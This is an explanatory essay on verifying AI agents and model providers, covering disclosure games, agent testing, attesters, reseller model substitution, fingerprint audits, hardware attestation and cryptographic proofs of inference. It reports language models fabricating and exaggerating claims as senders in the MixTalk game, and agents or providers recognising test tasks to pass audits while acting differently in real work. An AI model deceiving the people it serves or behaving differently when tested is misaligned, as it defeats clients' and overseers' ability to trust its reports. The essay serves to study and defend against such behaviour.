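*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling with 324 people, most of them undergraduates, over 45 rounds. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when receivers guessed high, so in theory senders should report every number above 1.

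Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. Hiding low numbers helped senders because receivers guessed too high after silence. In a version with numbers up to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average after silence, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.6. People who played both roles were shrewd as senders but still too trusting as receivers. Seeing the true number after every round helped, lowering the average guess after silence to 1.9, compared with about 2.3 without feedback. Senders eventually hid little except the lowest numbers.

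### A tournament with a few checks

Most listings mix claims a client can check with ones it can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this mixture with a game called MixTalk. The sender sees a hidden profile of 12 or 24 attributes, each scored from 0 to 4, and half of them are checkable. It makes claims about as many attributes as it likes, pays for each claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. The receiver can buy two to four checks in the 12-attribute game and three to eight in the 24-attribute game, though some checks are unreliable. It then estimates the whole profile.

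The game has three settings: job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car listings. In the insurance setting, for example, the receiver can check whether the clinical documents are complete but not how necessary the treatment was. In all three settings, the receiver gains when its estimates are accurate, while the sender gains when the receiver's estimates are accurate for some attributes and high for others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its entire reward for persuasion and is still charged for its claims. Both sides know these rules and how the attributes tend to be related.

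Five models played every role against one another, with 90 episodes for each pairing. The table gives average results for the smaller game. A receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus what it spent on checks.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
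| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders are mostly poor receivers, and vice versa. Kimi was among the best senders and a poor receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. Over both sizes of game, the rank correlation between the two skills is −0.8 for the four reasoning models, but about 0.1 when GPT-4.1-mini is included, because it did badly in both roles. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer shouldn't assume that a persuasive model will also be hard to persuade.

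The receivers judged profiles about equally accurately, so the tournament mostly measured how economically they checked. GPT-4.1-mini came last because it spent nearly four times as much on checks as GPT-5-mini did.

### How senders lied

In the study, fabrication means a false claim about a checkable attribute, and exaggeration means a false claim about an uncheckable one. Kimi and Grok each had a fabrication score of 0.20 in the smaller game, where Kimi was the most successful sender. In the larger game, Kimi's score stayed at 0.20 and receivers caught it more often. Grok's score fell to 0.09, and Grok overtook Kimi as the most successful sender. GPT-4.1-mini neither fabricated nor exaggerated, yet its payoff in the smaller game was only 0.06 below Kimi's. Lying may therefore have gained the senders little, though the models also differed in other ways.

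To see how checks affect lying, the researchers replayed the game between Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and no checks were available, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute Grok mentioned, fabrication largely disappeared, but Grok left out unfavourable attributes instead. GPT-5-mini was most accurate when it saw the true values automatically and least accurate when it had no checks. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

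In theory, senders gain nothing by omitting information if the receiver is suspicious. But in the larger game, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated omitted attributes at about their usual average, treating the omission as neutral. Some omissions weren't meant to hide anything, since each claim carried a penalty for the sender. Still, a client agent may need an explicit instruction to ask why a seller left something out.

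The researchers also tried to improve Grok as a receiver by giving it a short playbook. They found the receiver that did best in each past episode, then calculated how often these winners checked each attribute and how many checks they used. They put these figures in Grok's prompt and capped its checks at 1.25 times the winners' average.

| | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's payoff as receiver | +0.8% | +6.5% |
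| Thrift in checking | +3.1% | +18.7% |
| Worst average shortfall from the best receiver seen | −5.1% | −23.6% |

The gains came mainly from running fewer checks, with no loss of accuracy. The test also reused the senders' original messages, so it doesn't show what would happen once senders learned that Grok was checking less.

### Which checks are worth buying

A check is useful to a client only if the result could change its decision. Suppose that a client gains G from hiring a capable agent, loses L from hiring an incapable one, and believes with probability p that the agent is capable. A check that always reveals the truth is worth the smaller of

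pG and (1 − p)L.

With G = 1 and L = 3, the check is worth 0.03 when the client is 99% sure that the agent is capable, and 0.10 when it is only 10% sure. The check is worth the most, 0.75, when the client is 75% sure and therefore undecided. A client with a small budget should therefore spend it on close decisions and skip checking claims that would not change what it does.

Checks can also deter lies, and they do this better when the receiver chooses them at random. Suppose a sender gains 0.50 by being honest, 0.55 by telling a lie that nobody detects, and nothing if a check exposes the lie. Lying is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is below about 9%. If a receiver spreads two reliable checks at random over six claims, each claim has a one in three chance of being checked, which is far above that threshold. If it always checks the same two, the sender can lie about the other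 four without being caught. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tests a similar idea with language-model agents that explain their decisions to one another. With random audits of partly checkable explanations, the agents coordinated in ambiguous situations where actions alone were not enough, but without audits the explanations were unreliable.

### The Trust Layer

Mittal proposes a "Trust Layer" on top of MCP and A2A. Its listings would carry the reliability figures, evidence and expiry dates described at the beginning. Before delegating real work, a client could send an agent a test task whose answer the client already knows. An independent attester could also test the agent and sign a statement of the result. Clients would share records of how past jobs turned out.

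The proposal depends on overclaiming costing more than it gains. Let g be what a provider gains when clients take it for capable. Suppose that proving ability costs a capable provider h and an incapable one h + c. Clients can tell the two apart if

h ≤ g and h + c > g.

This is Spence's argument about education, with tests in place of degrees. Mittal proves the condition but reports no measurements of a working system. In the paper's simulation, separation appears exactly where the proof predicts. This illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because the simulation uses no language models and Mittal chose every provider's reliability in advance.

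### A test of five tasks

Suppose, as with the track records described earlier, that a capable agent gets 95% of tasks right and a weak one 60%, with independent errors. Getting all five tasks right has a likelihood ratio of 0.95⁵/0.6⁵, or about 10, in favor of the agent being capable. The last column shows how confident a client should be that the agent is capable after a pass, if it was 50% sure beforehand.

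| Test | Capable agent passes | Weak agent passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, no mistakes | 77% | 8% | 91% |
| 5 tasks, one mistake allowed | 98% | 34% | 74% |
| 10 tasks, one mistake allowed | 91% | 5% | 95% |

The ten-task test rejects fewer capable agents and passes fewer weak ones than the strict five-task test. A client can save money on the strict test by stopping at the first mistake. It then uses 4.5 tasks on average with a capable agent and 2.3 with a weak one.

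The value of the test depends on how much work will follow. Suppose a wrong answer costs nine times what a right one brings in, so delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. Without a test, that chance is about 78%, so the client should do the work itself. If the agent passes the strict test, the chance rises to about 92%. If a test task costs a tenth of what a correct job is worth, the client can expect to recover the cost of testing, including tests that other agents failed, after about five jobs from an agent that passes.

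A test also deters overclaiming only if retakes carry a fee, because otherwise a weak agent can keep trying until it passes. A capable agent needs 1.3 attempts on average to pass the strict test, and a weak one needs 12.9. If passing is worth 10 to each, any fee between about 0.8 and 7.7 per attempt will attract the capable agent and deter the weak one.

### Agents that recognise the test

This arithmetic assumes that an agent works the same way in a test as in a real job. A provider that can recognise test tasks could send them to a better model, or have a person answer them.

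Suppose one weak provider in five does this and passes as often as a capable one. The pass rate among weak providers rises from 8% to about 22%, and a pass raises the client's confidence that a provider is capable from 50% to only 78%. Adding more tasks can't fully fix this, because weak providers will still pass at least a fifth as often as capable ones. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 5, and confidence can't exceed 83%.

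A client can do better by making tests indistinguishable from ordinary work. It could mix tasks with known answers into its real ones, or recheck a random sample of finished jobs. Rechecking takes more work because somebody has to find the right answer, but the provider can't tell in advance which jobs will be checked.

### Testing on behalf of others

A client with only one job for an agent can't recover the cost of a good test. An attester that tests agents for many clients can spread that cost among them, but they then have to trust it. Mittal compares the attester's proper role to a notary's. It should publish the benchmark it ran, the random settings it used, and a signed transcript that others can reproduce. A public log would preserve these statements, as browser makers already require for the certificates that identify websites. Clients could also compare an attester's predictions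 with their own results, and the attester could put up a deposit. If clients distrusted every attester, they could go back to testing agents themselves.

Mittal concedes that a provider and an attester could still profit from colluding until clients noticed, and that clients can use a log to detect an invented result but not a biased choice of tests. An attester also has to choose between a public test, which agents can memorise, and a private one, which clients can't rerun.

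Providers can also choose which results to show. A weak agent that takes the strict five-task test with ten attesters has a 55% chance of passing at least once, and its provider can hide the failures. If the log recorded every attempt, a client could count the agent's tests and know when a provider was withholding a result, as Milgrom's argument requires. An agent with no results could also prove that it had not taken a logged test.

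### Models swapped after testing

Even an honest test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Mittal therefore proposes that evidence expire after a set time, and immediately when the provider changes the underlying model. Immediate expiry works only if the provider announces the change.

Suppose a provider has a 1% chance each day of quietly replacing a capable model with a weak one. A client that was 91% confident in the model after a test should be about 85% confident a week later and 67% confident after thirty days. The right expiry date for a test result depends on how often providers make such changes, and thirty days may be too long in some markets.

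Occasional spot checks can reveal a change sooner. A capable agent fails 5% of spot checks and a weak one fails 40%. If a client hides one task with a known answer among every twenty jobs, a newly weakened agent will first fail a spot check after about fifty jobs on average. A weak agent is eight times as likely as a capable one to fail any given check, so a single failure is a good reason to run a full test again, but it doesn't prove that the provider changed anything.

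### Errors along a chain

Checks become more valuable when agents delegate to one another. The 61% given at the beginning for three agents in a row is 0.85³, which holds if their errors are independent. Otherwise, the figure could be as low as 55%, if the agents never fail on the same job, or as high as 85%, if they always fail on the same jobs.

Mittal calculates the benefit of checking each step. If an agent is right with probability r and a check catches a share v of its errors, the step's effective reliability becomes

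1 − (1 − r)(1 − v).

With r = 0.85 and v = 0.5, the formula gives 92.5% per step and 79% for the chain. But it assumes that someone corrects every error the check finds. If the client can only discard work that fails a check, the chain still produces a right answer 61% of the time. It produces a wrong answer 18% of the time, down from 39%, and no answer the remaining 21%.

Having several agents do the same step and taking a majority vote can also help. If three independent agents are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. However, Mittal notes that agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 85% of the time, even though the client pays for three agents.

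If a client can check and correct only one step, it should choose the least reliable one. In a chain whose steps are right 95%, 85% and 70% of the time, correcting every error in the last step raises the chain's reliability from 57% to 81%, while correcting those in the first raises it only to 60%. If the client can check the final answer directly, one check covers errors from every step, though it may not show which agent made them.

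## A service that says which model it runs

A good test result is no use to a client if the agent has since switched to another model, so clients also depend on a narrower claim, "I am model X". This claim matters most when a company resells access to other companies' models. The reseller chooses where to send each request and earns more if a cheaper model answers, while the buyer sees only the returned text. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 187 academic papers whose experiments had gone through 17 unofficial resellers.

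Developers face similar suspicions. Anthropic alleges that Chinese AI labs passed customers' prompts to Claude through fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

### Asking the model

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is, but its answer depends on its training text and on any instructions the provider has put before the question. Training text often mentions a few famous models, so a lesser-known model may identify itself as one of them.

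*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. It also collected earlier cases, such as Google's Bard saying in Chinese that Baidu had developed it. The confused models' outputs differed clearly from those of the models they named, so the researchers attributed the confusion to hallucination rather than copying. *Just Ask* (2026) found a similar rate: 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

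A dishonest provider can pass this check by giving the model a one-sentence instruction. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told three models other than LLaMA "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", and the models identified themselves correctly much less often. Even without such an instruction, models usually named only their family and developer. They were right less than 5% of the time when asked about their size or whether the provider had compressed them to save memory.

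### Benchmark scores

A client can instead give the service a published test and compare its score with the model's known score. Zhang and colleagues did this with three resellers. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each reseller.

Most substitutions are harder to detect. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" seemed to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two models directly, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on difficult science questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%, but on competition mathematics the scores were 14.4% and 3.3%. A client that had tested only science would have missed the substitution. Compression is even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that it lowered one large Llama model's score on a general knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%.

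The client has to pay for every test question, and a provider can pass by recognising the published questions and sending only those to the real model. A lower score doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model, because it may have changed the real model's settings instead.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Models can differ in how often they give a particular short answer. When asked to name a smell, most answer "lavender", but a few regularly answer "petrichor". An auditor can put the same question many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model it claims to run, then compare how often each answer comes up. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five questions, each with a short list of answers to choose from.

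Suppose one question asks for a colour, and each service answers it 50 times.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Reseller | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Expected from each if both run the same model | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The expected counts are the averages of the two rows above them. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by its expected count:

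χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The red answers contribute 25/25 twice, the blue ones nothing, and the green ones 25/10 twice, so χ² = 7. With three possible answers, two services running the same model would have a probability of about e^(−7/2), or 3%, of producing a value at least this large. With twice as many answers in the same proportions, χ² would be 14 and the probability 0.09%.

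An auditor that asks five questions and flags a service when any of them gives a probability below 5% will flag about 23% of honest services. Miao and colleagues therefore combine the five probabilities into one. They convert each probability p into tan[π(½ − p)], average the results and convert the average back. A probability of 0.5 becomes zero, and a very small one becomes a very large number that dominates the average. If the colour question gives 3% and the other four give 50%, the combined probability is 14%, which is too high to justify a flag.

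Miao and colleagues tested this method on 16 models, with each model posing as each of the others. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the method's decisions were correct more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to build a reference that later audits could reuse.

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by switching models for only some requests. If the reseller above sent one request in five to the cheaper model, its expected counts would be 28, 15 and 7. The gaps would be a fifth as large and χ² would fall to about 0.4, so the auditor would need about 17 times as many answers for equally strong evidence. Cai and colleagues found the same problem with the test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares longer responses. When a compressed model supplied a fifth of the answers, the test flagged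 the mixture barely more often than it would have flagged an honest service.

A provider could also send questions it suspects are audits to the model it claims to run. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows that a developer can train a cheap model to pass fingerprint checks as an expensive one.

### What audits have found

Two more audits rely on answers alone. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) built profiles of 94 models from one-word answers, and 40 answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared each reseller with the official service by how many knowledge questions it answered correctly. The table includes results from *Model Equality Testing* as Parikh reports them.

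| Audit | What it tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Equality Testing* | 31 services offering Llama models | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 services: eight models at each of three unofficial resellers | 11 |
| Parikh | 96 offers of 13 open models on the marketplace OpenRouter | 4 |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 | 9 |

A flag means that the answers differ from the reference, which can happen for innocent reasons. Parikh's audit cost $7.20 in total, which made it affordable to investigate the four mismatches. One was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained.

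The fourth was sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st among the 94 candidates. When asked its name, it gave Gemma 4 in two of three replies. A model's answer about its own identity is weak evidence, but Maverick from two other providers gave Llama every time, and this answer contradicted the seller's claim. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and the service charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages. Those are exactly Gemma 4's counts, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Within a week of Parikh's report, the service had disappeared from OpenRouter.

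Without this kind of follow-up, a flag can be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tried their fingerprint test on six services they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, so a cheating service is about 32 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. If one service in twenty cheats, a flagged service still has a 37% chance of being honest.

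Results also change over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. Price was an uncertain predictor of flags. In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the other ten, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

### Token probabilities

Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write, and some services report a few of these probabilities. The same model reading the same text should produce nearly the same probabilities, so a single response gives an auditor many precise numbers to compare. Cai and colleagues conclude that comparing them can reveal even compression or a minor version change to the model, although the numbers also shift slightly with the hardware and software.

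The auditor needs its own copy of the model, which rules out auditing most closed models. It also needs the provider to report probabilities, and in March 2025 four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed did not. A dishonest provider can stop reporting them, or run the model it claims to run whenever it suspects an audit.

Without a reference copy, a client can still compare a service's current output probabilities with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected changes at several providers this way, including three in one model between August and October 2025. This would help a client decide when to repeat a test, but it can't show which model was running when the tracking began. Some changes are also trivial, as in one case where the probabilities stayed the same and only the way the service split up text seemed to have changed.

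### Hardware attestation

The methods so far infer the model from its behaviour. With hardware attestation, a chip instead signs a statement about the software it is running. That software runs in a protected area of the processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

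To cover the model too, the measured software computes a digest of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A digest is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The client compares this digest with that of the model it is paying for. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that also signs a statement tying the model, the input and the system prompt to one particular output. By contrast, a signature on an agent card covers only the card's text.

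To pass with the wrong model, a provider would have to extract a key from the chip or exploit a flaw in the hardware or the measured software. The client therefore has to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. Running a model this way is only slightly slower. Cai and colleagues measured a 15% slowdown when a small model handled one request at a time, but only 3% with 64 requests at once. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the slowdown is close to zero for a model with 70 billion parameters.

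Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because the provider has to install suitable hardware and let clients inspect the software around the model. Clients also need the correct digest, which only the developer can supply for a closed model. A matching digest therefore shows that the weights match the developer's file, but not how the developer made them.

### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each response, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that response from the client's request. The client can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights or repeating the work. Of the six methods, this comes closest to an index, because in practice a provider can't produce a valid proof of a computation it can't carry out.

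Proofs are still slow to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. Figures in *Sable* (2026) put zkLLM's proving time at about 0.4 seconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model. The Sable system takes about 0.02 seconds per token on a model more than twice that size, but it uses a faster processor and doesn't hide the weights.

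Many of these systems also prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which can differ from what the service runs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the service unchanged and checks a random sample of its calculations afterwards. Proving a response from a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds.

Sampling weakens the guarantee. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that providers usually cheat more crudely in practice, by sending a whole response to a cheaper model, which makes every sampled calculation wrong.

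*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a service can give a valid proof about hidden weights without running a full-sized model. The client would therefore need separate evidence about the quality of the model behind the commitment.

### The right model can still do the wrong thing

The three resellers that answered about 37% of the medical questions correctly all passed Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint test for Gemini-2.5-flash. The test could have been wrong, or the resellers could have run the right model with settings or instructions that made its answers less accurate. Either way, a client that checked only the model's identity would have accepted a service that got most of the questions wrong.

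Resellers can also interfere with requests and bills. Four of the resellers Wu and colleagues tested returned tool calls even though the researchers had switched tools off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and the account balance at one showed that it charged for the extra tokens.

Extra tokens can come from hidden instructions. Parikh found that a one-line question billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o was billed as 1,247 on Grok 4.7, bought through OpenRouter. Most of the surplus was the same block of text each time, but Parikh could not read it. Attestation or a proof can show that a provider has not changed such a block since committing to it. But if the text stays secret, the client can't tell whether it instructs the model to be polite or to recommend the provider's own products.

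*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to link a model's identity to its quality. An auditor's software tests the model's secret weights inside protected hardware, for example on how well the model resists malicious instructions, and issues a certificate linking the score to the weights' digest. When a service later attests to the same digest, the client knows that the score belongs to the model it is using. This would solve the problem of providers swapping models after a test. But the certificate covers only the weights, so the client would also need to see the provider's instructions or have someone test the model with them in place. Even if the certified score were 91% on indemnification clauses, the client would still have to find the nine summaries in a hundred that named the wrong party.
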